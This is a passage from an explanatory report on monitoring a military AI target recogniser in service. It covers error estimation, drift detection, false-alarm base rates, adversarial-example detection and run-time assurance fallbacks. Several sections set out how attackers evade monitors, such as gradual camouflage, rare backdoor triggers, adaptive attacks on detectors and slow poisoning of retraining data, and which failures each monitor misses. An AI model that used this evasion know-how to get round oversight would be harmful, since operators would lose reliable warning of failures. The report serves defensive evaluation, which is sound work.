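Zang and colleagues tested similar methods on a problem closer to military use, finding targets at sea with radar. They used 71 recordings of about a minute each, which a coastal radar in China made over three days in November 2022, in conditions from fairly calm to rough. They trained each of eight detectors on part of a single recording and estimated its accuracy on the other 70.

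The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. The radar figures weight each range of true error rates equally, so the many easy recordings don't hide poor estimates on the difficult ones. Li and colleagues used an ordinary average, so the first column isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Method | Photographs and skin images | Radar, two classes | Radar, five classes |
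|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.3 (after temperature scaling) | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.4 | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | Not tested | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | Not tested | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence methods failed because the detectors often remained confident when they were wrong. The estimates were least accurate in the recordings where the detectors made the most errors, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

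Zang and colleagues propose a method, optimal transport, that compares the mix of outputs with the mix of labels in the training data. Suppose 20 per cent of the training examples were targets, but the detector now reports a target, with near certainty, in 45 per cent of cases. If targets still make up 20 per cent of cases, the detector must be wrong in at least 25 per cent of them all. The method calculates the smallest amount of probability that would have to move between classes to restore the training mix, and uses it as the estimated error rate. A version with a threshold counts the examples whose probabilities would have to shift unusually far, so that a few extreme ones don't distort the result.

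The method depends on the real mix of classes staying the same. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) states this assumption in its account of an earlier version of the method. The assumption was probably close to true in the radar experiment, where two of the four target classes were steel buoys and a third was a simulated target that the researchers had added. In a war, the enemy decides how many launchers to move into an area. If launchers rise from 20 to 45 per cent of the vehicles there and the recogniser labels every vehicle correctly, the method would still report an error rate of about 25 per cent.

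The experiment may also make the confidence methods look worse than they would be in service, since no navy would train a detector on part of one minute-long recording. With more varied training data, the changes would be smaller. But a gap between 27 points and 2 is large enough to justify testing any estimator on recordings from the department's own sensors before relying on it.

A monitor can also run a second model alongside the first and count how often they disagree. Zang and colleagues warn that two models with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes, which this count would miss. A second model from a different supplier, trained on different images, should give better warning.

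### GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training

The National Academies committee based its warning about GPT-4's guardrails on two calibration charts from OpenAI's technical report, which plot how often the model's answers were correct against the probability it gave them. One chart shows the model before post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid unwanted answers, and the other shows it afterwards. Answers with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.8 were correct less often after post-training than before. Neither chart shows GPT-4 with an external monitor.

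A model's calibration can get worse while its accuracy stays the same. This happens if it continues to answer 70 per cent of questions correctly but raises its stated confidence from 70 to 90 per cent. The committee overlooked this distinction when it took the charts to show that the answers had become less correct overall.

The charts do matter for monitors that use confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one language model. The original version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. The comparison covers only one family of models, but its result agrees with OpenAI's and suggests that the type of post-training affects calibration. A supplier's update could therefore invalidate a confidence threshold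 without making the model less accurate, so engineers should recalibrate the monitor after every update.

### Sets of labels instead of single answers

Conformal methods turn a model's confidence into a set of possible labels, such as "truck or launcher", that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. To get 90 per cent coverage, developers might take 99 labelled images and, for each one, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct label from 1. They sort the results from smallest to largest and take the 90th. If that value is 0.7, the system will report every label with a probability of at least 0.3 for each new image.

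A monitor can track the average size of these sets, which grows as the model becomes less certain. When some true labels arrive, it can also check whether 90 per cent of the sets contained the correct label. Li and colleagues stress that this proportion, called coverage, differs from accuracy. For example, a recogniser that always answered "truck or launcher" could have perfect coverage but be useless to an operator.

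The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the labelled ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that coverage fell from 72 per cent to 54 and then 38 as zoom distortion of the images became more severe. One correction that used unlabelled images from the new conditions raised these figures to 92, 89 and 82 per cent, though coverage still fell as the distortion worsened.

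### Combining a few labels with many outputs

A monitor doesn't have to choose between labels and indirect evidence. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label most of the data and a few human labels to correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

error rate = disagreement on unlabelled images + (true error rate on labelled images − disagreement on labelled images)

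Suppose the second model disagrees with the recogniser on 12 per cent of the unlabelled images. On 100 images that analysts have labelled, the recogniser is wrong on 9 per cent and the second model disagrees with it on 7 per cent. Disagreement therefore understates the error rate by about 2 points, so the estimated error rate on the unlabelled images is 12 + (9 − 7) = 14 per cent. If the second model is poor, the method can give it less weight.

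The monitor keeps a running average of the error rate since deployment and calculates a cautious lower limit for it. It raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds an upper limit for the error rate before deployment by more than a tolerance set by the user. The user also sets the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the system runs. The 100-label monitor has no such guarantee, and its false-alarm rate of 3 per cent per window adds up to a 58 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 30 windows.

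In one experiment, the combined monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step while noise gradually made the images harder to classify. The true error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no labels never raised an alarm during the test. In a second experiment, on a language model that answered questions, the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530, after the model had passed the limit at step 280. A better second model shortened the average time to an alarm, from 509 steps with the weakest one tried to 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

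These gains are modest, and all the alarms came late. One reason for the delay is the running average. If the recogniser has processed 1,000 windows at a 5 per cent error rate and the rate then jumps to 15 per cent, the average will take another 1,000 windows to reach 10 per cent. CUSUM avoids this because its sum returns to zero while the model is performing well. A unit using the combined method could restart the average before each mission, although the guarantee would then cover only one mission at a time.

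### Fixed limits, second sensors and mission results

A monitor can catch some obvious errors without statistics by checking the system's outputs against fixed limits. For example, it can flag a truck reported to be driving at 300 km/h or a launcher reported in the middle of a lake. Engineers can write these limits before the system is fielded, and checking them takes very little computing. Operators can also understand the alarms, which may not be true of alarms triggered by a change in entropy. But fixed limits catch only implausible errors, so they would miss a launcher labelled as a truck on an ordinary road.

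A second sensor can catch some plausible errors. Suppose a camera and a radar each decide whether a launcher is present, with error rates of a and b. If their errors are independent, they disagree at a rate of:

d = a × (1 − b) + b × (1 − a)

If a camera is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a radar is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they disagree 14 per cent of the time. If the camera's error rate rises to 15 per cent, disagreement rises to 22 per cent. The monitor can detect this increase without access to the right answers, but it can't identify which sensor has got worse unless there is a third. The two sensors also have to observe the same place at nearly the same time, and the monitor has to match their reports correctly, or it will count matching errors as disagreement.

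Mission results come closest to what the commander cares about. A unit could record how many reported launchers a patrol or another aircraft later confirmed. But this evidence usually arrives late, and a launcher that can't be found may have driven away. Follow-up also tends to cover the vehicles the recogniser reported, so it reveals little about those the recogniser missed.

Operators' corrections arrive sooner. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes self-driving cars that save data when the AI and the driver disagree, and a drone could do the same when an operator changes a label. But some corrections will be missing. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops expected users to ignore requests for feedback or respond only when unhappy. A fall in corrections could mean that the model has improved or that tired operators are correcting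 it less.

### Monitoring from a small drone

Developers usually test these methods on powerful computers with all the data available. A drone must run the monitor on whatever computing power the recogniser leaves free. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to check size, weight, power, cost, cooling and computing capacity early. Averages, CUSUM and ATC need only a few operations per output. A second model may need as much computing as the recogniser itself, but the drone could run it on one frame in 30 and still get a comparison every second.

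Poor radio links limit what the drone can send back. Many commercial monitoring tools assume a constant, fast connection, which the National Academies committee did not expect in most Air Force operations, especially in a crisis. Video at 5 megabits a second takes up 2.25 gigabytes an hour, but a four-byte confidence score for each frame adds up to only about 0.4 megabytes an hour. The drone could therefore calculate its statistics on board, send the scores and a small sample of images, and store the rest until it lands. The committee wanted aircraft to record sensor data in a form that developers can use for retraining. This requirement has to be in the aircraft's specification from the start.

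Records can also be scattered across systems. The drone may store the images, while a ground station stores the operator's corrections and an intelligence unit holds the eventual confirmation. Rao and colleagues found that scattered logs are a common obstacle, and workshop participants asked how to monitor systems on isolated, secure networks. Analysts can't match a late confirmation to the output it confirms unless every record carries a shared identifier and an accurate time.

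Labels that arrive a week late are still worth collecting because they can show whether the monitor's estimate for that week was right, even though they come too late to prevent that week's errors. If ATC estimated accuracy at 93 per cent and the labels later show 80 per cent, engineers know that the threshold no longer fits the conditions.

The contract may be the hardest constraint to change later. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that rights to the training, validation and test data can affect test planning. They also affect monitoring. ATC needs the model's confidence scores and a threshold calculated from labelled validation images. A distribution test needs reference images, and optimal transport needs the mix of labels in the training data. A supplier that regards all of this as proprietary could deliver a recogniser that returns only labels. The department would then have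 to rely on fixed limits, other sensors and hand-labelled samples, and it would need the right to keep the images even for hand labelling.

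## Which failures monitors detect and which they miss

The National Academies committee recommended monitors for attacks meant to "degrade overall performance". Narrower attacks may barely change the averages that most monitors track.

The same distinction applies to poisoning. According to the US standards institute's guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), broad poisoning usually shows up in measures such as precision and recall, while targeted poisoning and backdoors affect only a small set of inputs.

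### Eight failures and five kinds of monitor

The table applies this reasoning to the target recogniser. The entries are inferences from how each monitor works, and some could differ for a particular system.

| Failure | Hand-labelled sample | Inputs | Confidence | Fixed limits on outputs | Mission results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Likely: errors rise in every window | Likely: images differ from the reference set | Often: confidence tends to fall on damaged images | Sometimes: vehicles may appear to jump | Late: patrols find fewer targets |
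| Weather | Likely, if accuracy falls | Likely, even if the change is harmless | Often, but the model may be confidently wrong | Rarely: a missed truck breaks no limit | Late: weather may also delay patrols |
| Slow drift | Likely, if errors add up across windows | Likely with a fixed reference set, less so with an updated one | Sometimes: daily changes are small | Rarely: outputs stay plausible | Late: the mission may have changed too |
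| Broad poisoning | Likely: many outputs are wrong | No: incoming images are normal | Sometimes: the model may have learned its errors with confidence | Sometimes: a few errors may be impossible | Late: many reports prove wrong |
| Evasion by a single target | Rarely: few sampled images show the target | Rarely: one object barely changes the average | Rarely, for the same reason | Rarely: a missing launcher breaks no limit | Possibly, if another source finds the launcher |
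| Dormant backdoor | No: outputs are correct | No: no trigger is present | No: scores are normal | No: outputs are plausible | No: nothing has failed yet |
| Triggered backdoor | Rarely, if the trigger is rare | Rarely: the trigger is a small part of the scene | Rarely: the model may be confident in the planted label | Rarely: a "truck" on a road is plausible | Possibly, if someone checks the "truck" |
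| Extraction | No: answers are correct | Sometimes: queries may look unusual | Sometimes: attackers look for borderline cases | No: answers are plausible | No: missions are unaffected |

Dormant backdoors and model extraction both leave the model's answers correct, so performance monitors miss them. Inspectors have to look for backdoors before the model enters service, although even they may miss a cryptographic one. Network defenders can look for extraction in the query logs.

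Mission results offer the best chance of exposing an attack that hides one launcher because, like a second sensor, they provide information from outside the image.

Slow drift can escape a monitor whose reference data keeps changing. NIST describes this problem in detectors that protect industrial control systems. Operators retrain these detectors on recent data because a plant's normal readings change over time. An attacker who imitates the readings of a corrupted sensor during retraining can make the detector treat them as normal, so that it misses the real attack.

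An enemy could evade the target recogniser's monitor in a similar way, by putting nets on another 2 per cent of its vehicles each week. Suppose the monitor compares each week with the one before and needs a change of 10 percentage points to raise an alarm. It would never raise one, although half the vehicles would have nets after six months. If it also compared each week with the original reference images, it would detect the change in the fifth week.

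### Two wrong outputs in 1,000

The monitor described earlier raises an alarm when analysts label 100 random outputs from a window and find ten errors. The recogniser is normally wrong 5 per cent of the time. If an enemy uses a trigger that corrupts 2 in every 1,000 outputs, all of which the recogniser would otherwise have got right, the error rate rises to 5.2 per cent and the chance of an alarm barely changes.

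| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in each window | Average number of windows until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (healthy) | 2.8% | 35 |
| 5.2% (rare trigger) | 3.5% | 28 |
| 10% | 55% | 1.8 |
| 15% | 94% | 1.1 |

In 82 per cent of windows, the sample contains no corrupted outputs. Analysts would have to label about 140,000 outputs to detect the trigger as reliably as the monitor detects a 15 per cent error rate, with the same false-alarm rate. At 100 a day, that would take almost four years.

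The damage could still be severe, because if launchers make up 1 per cent of the vehicles, 2 outputs in 1,000 amount to a fifth of all launchers. Scoring launchers separately would expose this, because their error rate would rise from 5 to 25 per cent and a sample of 100 launchers would almost certainly raise an alarm. Analysts would need to check about 10,000 random vehicles to find 100 launchers, which is a lot of work but far less than checking 140,000.

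Hospital data also support tracking scores separately. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a model for detecting 14 conditions in chest X-rays. When they changed the share of patients from one hospital site, scores averaged over all conditions moved by less than 3 per cent. Scores for individual conditions were more likely to reveal the change.

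Separate scores help only if the owner has chosen the right groups. If the trigger affects only one type of launcher, an average over all launchers may still hide the effect. The owner can't keep a separate score for every combination of vehicle, marking and place, because most of the groups would contain too few images.

### One attacked frame in 10,000

A monitor that examines every frame avoids the sampling problem, but it has far more opportunities to raise false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is:

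real share = (r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of frames under attack, d is the share of attacked frames that the monitor detects, and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose an enemy attacks one frame in 10,000, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of attacked frames with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The formula gives the share of alarms that are real as 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or about 0.9 per cent.

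At 30 frames a second, a drone records a million frames in a little over nine hours. In that time, the monitor would raise about 95 real alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones, or roughly one false alarm every three seconds. Even with perfect detection, just under 1 per cent of the alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 normal frames.

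*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that looks for intruders on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 records, about 66 per cent of alarms would be real if the software detected every intrusion, and 58 per cent if it detected only 70 per cent of them. The false-alarm rate therefore matters much more than the detection rate.

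These inputs were assumptions, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false. He added that security specialists had long known that the best time to defeat an ordinary burglar alarm is during the day, when staff are used to false alarms.

The calculation for the drone is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every frame separately. An attack on video usually lasts many frames, so engineers could require three suspicious frames in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. If errors were independent from frame to frame, the false-alarm rate would drop to one in a million and about 99 per cent of alarms would be real. The monitor would still detect about 86 per cent of attacks that lasted only three frames. But an odd shadow that makes one frame look suspicious will probably still be there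 in the next, so the improvement would be smaller, and engineers would have to measure it on recorded flights.

NIST cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a phishing detector in commercial use, which looks for fraudulent web pages and sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Of 4,600 cases that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 as adversarial. Many of the others may have been worth checking for different reasons. The count of 100 leaves out any attack that made the detector confidently wrong, since those cases never reached the analysts.

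### Can a monitor learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Engineers can often reduce false alarms with better data and tuning, but there are theoretical limits on how well a monitor can judge a single input. An out-of-distribution detector learns from normal data alone, then must decide whether a new input comes from a different distribution. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 proofs about when this is possible. They call detection learnable if, for every pairing of normal and unfamiliar data in an agreed set, the algorithm's error approaches that of the best available rule as it receives more normal examples.

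Provably, no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data for every possible pairing of normal and unfamiliar data, because in some pairings the two overlap. For example, a launcher under a tarpaulin may look exactly like a covered truck. The best rule for classifying such images depends on what share of them show launchers, which an algorithm can't learn from images of trucks alone, however many it receives.

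Detection can fail even when normal and unfamiliar data never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* without limiting the amount of training data, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and the algorithm cannot tell whether an image in a gap is unfamiliar or a normal one that was not in the training set.

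A guaranteed minimum distance between normal and unfamiliar data solves this problem. Suppose a monitor describes each image by its brightness alone, and no unfamiliar image is ever within 0.05 of a normal one. The training images have brightness levels of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.31. The monitor accepts any new image within 0.05 of one of these and flags the rest, so it accepts an image at 0.27 and flags one at 0.40. It will never accept an unfamiliar image, but it may flag some normal ones. These false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. If the normal data also stay within a known range, engineers can calculate in advance how many training images they need.

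Fang and colleagues also found cases where detection can be learned, including images that differ clearly from the training set in both content and style. For one common type of neural network, they proved that detection is learnable on non-overlapping data if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because the number is so large. A 1,000-pixel image with 256 brightness levels per pixel has about 10^2,408 possible versions. They concluded that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

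Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as good separation. These properties fit weather and sensor faults much better than attacks. A snow-covered valley may be far from every training image, but an evasion attacker tries to keep the altered image close to a normal one, and camouflage is meant to create overlap. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform against an enemy who can choose inputs without those properties.

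The proofs assume that the algorithm never trains on unfamiliar examples, but a red team can provide such examples. The National Academies committee proposed detection algorithms aimed at the vulnerabilities that red teams discover. This turns part of the problem into ordinary classification, though only for attacks the red team has collected.

### Why detecting an altered image is nearly as hard as labelling it

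Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting adversarial examples is only slightly easier than classifying them, even though a detector can reject an altered image without working out what it shows.

Suppose a detector labels an image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. Tramèr showed how to turn this detector into a classifier that labels the image correctly despite any change up to size ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

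The search must succeed because the original image is within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance. So if a detector is reliable against changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel, there is a classifier that withstands changes of 4.

Nobody could field this classifier, because the search would take far too long with a real neural network. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because a lack of data seems to have held back robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. This is a judgement about the research up to that time, not part of the proof. If it is right, anyone who claims to have built a very strong detector is also claiming a breakthrough in classification, and the detector claim deserves the same scepticism.

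Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector's results implied 75 per cent accuracy against changes for which the best existing classifier managed 30 per cent. Another was supposed to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which an attacker could use to turn one digit into another. A defence department could apply the same test to a supplier's claims before paying for a trial.

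The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches, which are probably more important for the target recogniser, because it needs a measure of size for which two changes of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of pixels in one continuous area. That measure doesn't meet the requirement, because two small patches at opposite corners of an image don't combine into one patch of twice the size. The theorem also applies only to detectors that examine just the altered input, so it doesn't limit what a second sensor can reveal.

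### Attackers who know about the detector

Published detectors of adversarial inputs have often failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. Such an attacker searches for a change to the input that makes the model err while keeping the detector's score below its alarm threshold.

Researchers now know to test detectors against attacks aimed at the classifier and the detector together. *GraphRectify* (2026), which describes a way to transfer detectors from one neural network to another, includes such attacks. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which discusses systems that process both images and text, concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines practical robustness, mathematical guarantees and the ability to run at scale.

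Defences against patches vary considerably in how well they work. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested several against both ordinary attacks and attacks designed with the defence in mind. The latter substantially bypassed many of the defences. SAC was easy to defeat, but PAD resisted attack well. PAD looks for areas that don't match the rest of the scene, using a model so large and complex that it is hard for an attacker to calculate which changes would help. A defence that relied on randomness was also relatively hard to attack.

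That kind of resistance may not last, because if a defence works by making the gradient hard to calculate, someone may find an attack that doesn't need the gradient. Defences that look for properties common to all effective patches seem more promising. An attacker who removes those properties to avoid detection also makes the patch less effective, so the defence is useful even when it doesn't detect the patch.

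### Field evidence on faults and drift

The evidence for monitors is stronger when nobody is trying to evade them, and much of it comes from hospitals. Kore and colleagues tested monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A monitor that compared both the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected the start and end of the first wave after a delay, even though the model's overall accuracy score barely changed.

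A stable score could mean that the alarm was unnecessary, or that the score did not reflect a change that mattered to some patients. Kore and colleagues recommend re-evaluating the model after such alarms. Re-evaluation would also make sense for the target recogniser when an enemy introduces a new type of vehicle, because a score based on the old types could stay high while the recogniser mislabelled every vehicle of the new type.

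Their monitor needed a lot of data. With samples of 500 images, it never detected an increase in the share of male patients, even a large one. With 4,000 images, it detected a 40 per cent increase. A drone records 4,000 frames in just over two minutes, but successive frames are so similar that it might need hours of flight to collect as much information. Sensitivity also varied in ways the researchers couldn't explain. The monitor detected a 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but missed increases in those over 65 until they reached 30 per cent. Engineers would therefore need to test a monitor separately on each kind of change they care about.

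A monitor can also provide some evidence that a model is still working. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a model that predicts blood culture results. Its accuracy stayed within statistical control limits for a year from October 2021, even though hospital procedures changed repeatedly and the patients included 328 cases of COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. The result supports continued use of the model, but a year without alarms doesn't show that the monitor would have detected a real failure.

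*Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison of six statistical methods on four systems that support clinical decisions. All six methods detected the known malfunctions, which included rules that had stopped working, but new faults may be harder to detect.

Early detection limits the harm even when the monitor can't identify the cause. If dirt on a lens cuts the recogniser's accuracy to 85 per cent, the monitor that samples 100 outputs a day will raise an alarm after 1.1 days on average. Without a monitor, the fault could continue until a crew noticed it or the drone came in for maintenance.

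### Making attacks costlier and easier to trace

A monitor also limits how much damage an attacker can do without being noticed. To keep the chance of an alarm below 10 per cent in each window of 100 labelled outputs, an attacker can corrupt at most about 13 outputs in 1,000. This greatly restricts an attacker who wants to make the recogniser useless across a whole front, but hardly affects one who wants to hide a single launcher.

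Poisoning involves a similar trade-off. According to NIST, methods that remove suspicious training data work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of it. Poisoning less data helps the attacker avoid detection but makes the attack less likely to succeed.

Many attackers also put in less effort than researchers do. In the phishing case, they cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using mathematical optimisation. A detector that an expert could defeat may still catch attacks like these. A defence department can't assume that a foreign military will put in as little effort as a phishing gang, although camouflage nets and decoys don't require optimisation either.

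A monitor's records can help investigators after an attack. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces a poisoning attack detected in service back to the training examples responsible. The developers can then remove those examples and look for others from the same source. Tracing an attack on the target recogniser requires the image that caused the wrong output, the version of the model that processed it, and the training data for that version. A drone that stores only confidence scores to save space could raise an alarm but would leave investigators without the image.

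## What follows an alarm, and how red teams test the whole chain

An alarm is useful only if responding to it leaves the mission better off than doing nothing. For the target recogniser, a unit has broadly four possible responses, which it can combine.

| Response | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the operator | A message says that recent launcher labels may be unreliable | The operator ignores it or doesn't know what to do |
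| Restrict the system | Labels still appear on the map, but nobody may fire on them alone | Wrong labels still mislead people, and attacks on real targets slow down |
| Switch to a fallback | An older model or a human analyst labels the video | The fallback may be less accurate |
| Withdraw and retrain | Engineers take the model out of service and correct it | The unit may wait weeks, and the new training data may be poisoned too |

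American policy requires some of these responses to be possible. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, forces must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Before the department fields an autonomous weapon, reviewers must also see evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct faults that appear in use.

### A simple controller beside a complex one

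Run-time assurance is an automatic form of fallback. A complex controller that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a neural network or a human pilot, runs the machine. A monitor switches control between it and a simpler controller that the engineers trust. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) call this arrangement the Simplex architecture in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*.

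The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this for pilots of the F-16 fighter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

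The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began that recovery manoeuvre immediately, and compares the path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path would enter the buffer, the system takes control until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground. The monitor only has to check that the recovery manoeuvre would still work, so it doesn't need to assess how well the pilot is flying.

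A ground vehicle heading for a wall gives a simpler version of the same check. The distance it needs to stop is:

d = v² / (2a)

Here v is the vehicle's speed and a is its braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop. A neural network can drive without restriction until the wall is 40 metres away, plus a margin, and then the simple controller brakes. Engineers can replace the network without verifying the braking rule again. But the guarantee depends on the numbers being right. If mud halves the braking deceleration, the vehicle needs 80 metres.

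The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped to develop the system, but it records every activation, so the Air Force can check the claims. Each new version of the aircraft still needs its own tests. Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to speed up installation after one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, and the two sides have had new flight software to test since July, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

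Full takeovers are abrupt, so some newer systems blend the two controllers. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The command that reaches the aircraft is:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The margin h measures how close the aircraft would come to a limit if the backup manoeuvre, a level turn, began at once. The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. With β = 1, the backup has 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 3, 37 per cent at a margin of 1, and all of it at zero.

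The pilots tried to break the limits, which makes this a small red-team exercise against a fallback. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but in the test that capped the load at 4g, the measured load exceeded the cap by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay. A limit that must never be exceeded therefore needs a buffer at least as large as the overshoot.

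### Why target identification has no equivalent of pulling up

A minimum altitude is easy to write as a rule that the aircraft's height minus the minimum must stay above zero. An altimeter can check it without any information about the controller. Nobody has a comparable rule for deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher. If engineers had a simple and reliable one, they could use it instead of the recogniser. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements by itself.

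The Department of Defense guidebook's decision module checks whether the model is in familiar conditions, not whether its label is right. It can therefore miss the error when a backdoored model mislabels a launcher in an image that looks ordinary.

Target identification also has no safe default. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulling up is nearly always safe. But a recogniser that reports nothing when its confidence is low leaves real launchers off the map, and one that reports every uncertain vehicle as a launcher could get a truck driver killed. Which error is worse depends on how people use the labels.

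Engineers can still apply simple rules to what a system does with a label. Software could stop a weapon from firing outside a set area, or require a second sensor to confirm the target. Those rules limit the harm a wrong label can cause, but a truck inside the permitted area would still be in danger if both sensors misidentified it as a launcher.

### When the fallback is worse

Suppose the recogniser is wrong 5 per cent of the time normally and 30 per cent of the time during an attack. The fallback is an older model that is wrong 15 per cent of the time in all conditions. The monitor detects every attack immediately but raises a false alarm in 3 per cent of normal windows.

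| Share of windows under attack | Average error without the monitor | Average error with the monitor and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.25% | 5.40% |
| 2% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 6.3% |

If fewer than about one window in 50 contains an attack, switching does more harm than good on average, even with perfect detection. The average isn't the only consideration, because an attack may come during the mission that matters most. But it is a reason to choose a milder response to a doubtful alarm, such as asking an analyst to check some images, and to switch only on strong evidence.

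An older model may also share the fault. If the supplier trained both versions on the same poisoned images, the same trigger may work on both. A red team should therefore try every successful attack on the fallback as well.

Under the guidebook, testers check that the fallback performs the mission adequately whenever it takes over, that switching in both directions is timely, and that the combined system doesn't develop new faults. If the fallback is a person, testers also have to look for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias. An analyst who has watched correct labels for six hours may need several minutes to take over, and may be out of practice at finding launchers unaided.

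### How people respond to alarms

The designers of Auto GCAS worried about false alarms from the start. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Collision avoidance came last because pilots would switch off a system that got in their way. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to get the system switched off.

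In a 1995 study to find out when intervention is unnecessary, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the pilots' choices to decide that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery would be too late, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. A recogniser's designers have no comparable moment to wait for, because an alert operator may not be able to tell that a label is wrong.

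Operators can learto dismiss warnings that are frequent and poorly explained. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, describes a radiation-therapy machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one of them unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. A specific message such as "launcher labels unreliable since 14:10, check by eye" would be more useful to an operator than "confidence anomaly".

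People also ignore warnings when a system seems to be working well. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the car failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The paper defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, and divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person does nothing because no alert sounded. A monitor can cause errors of omission, because an operator who trusts it may stop checking the recogniser and will then miss the same narrow attacks that the monitor misses.

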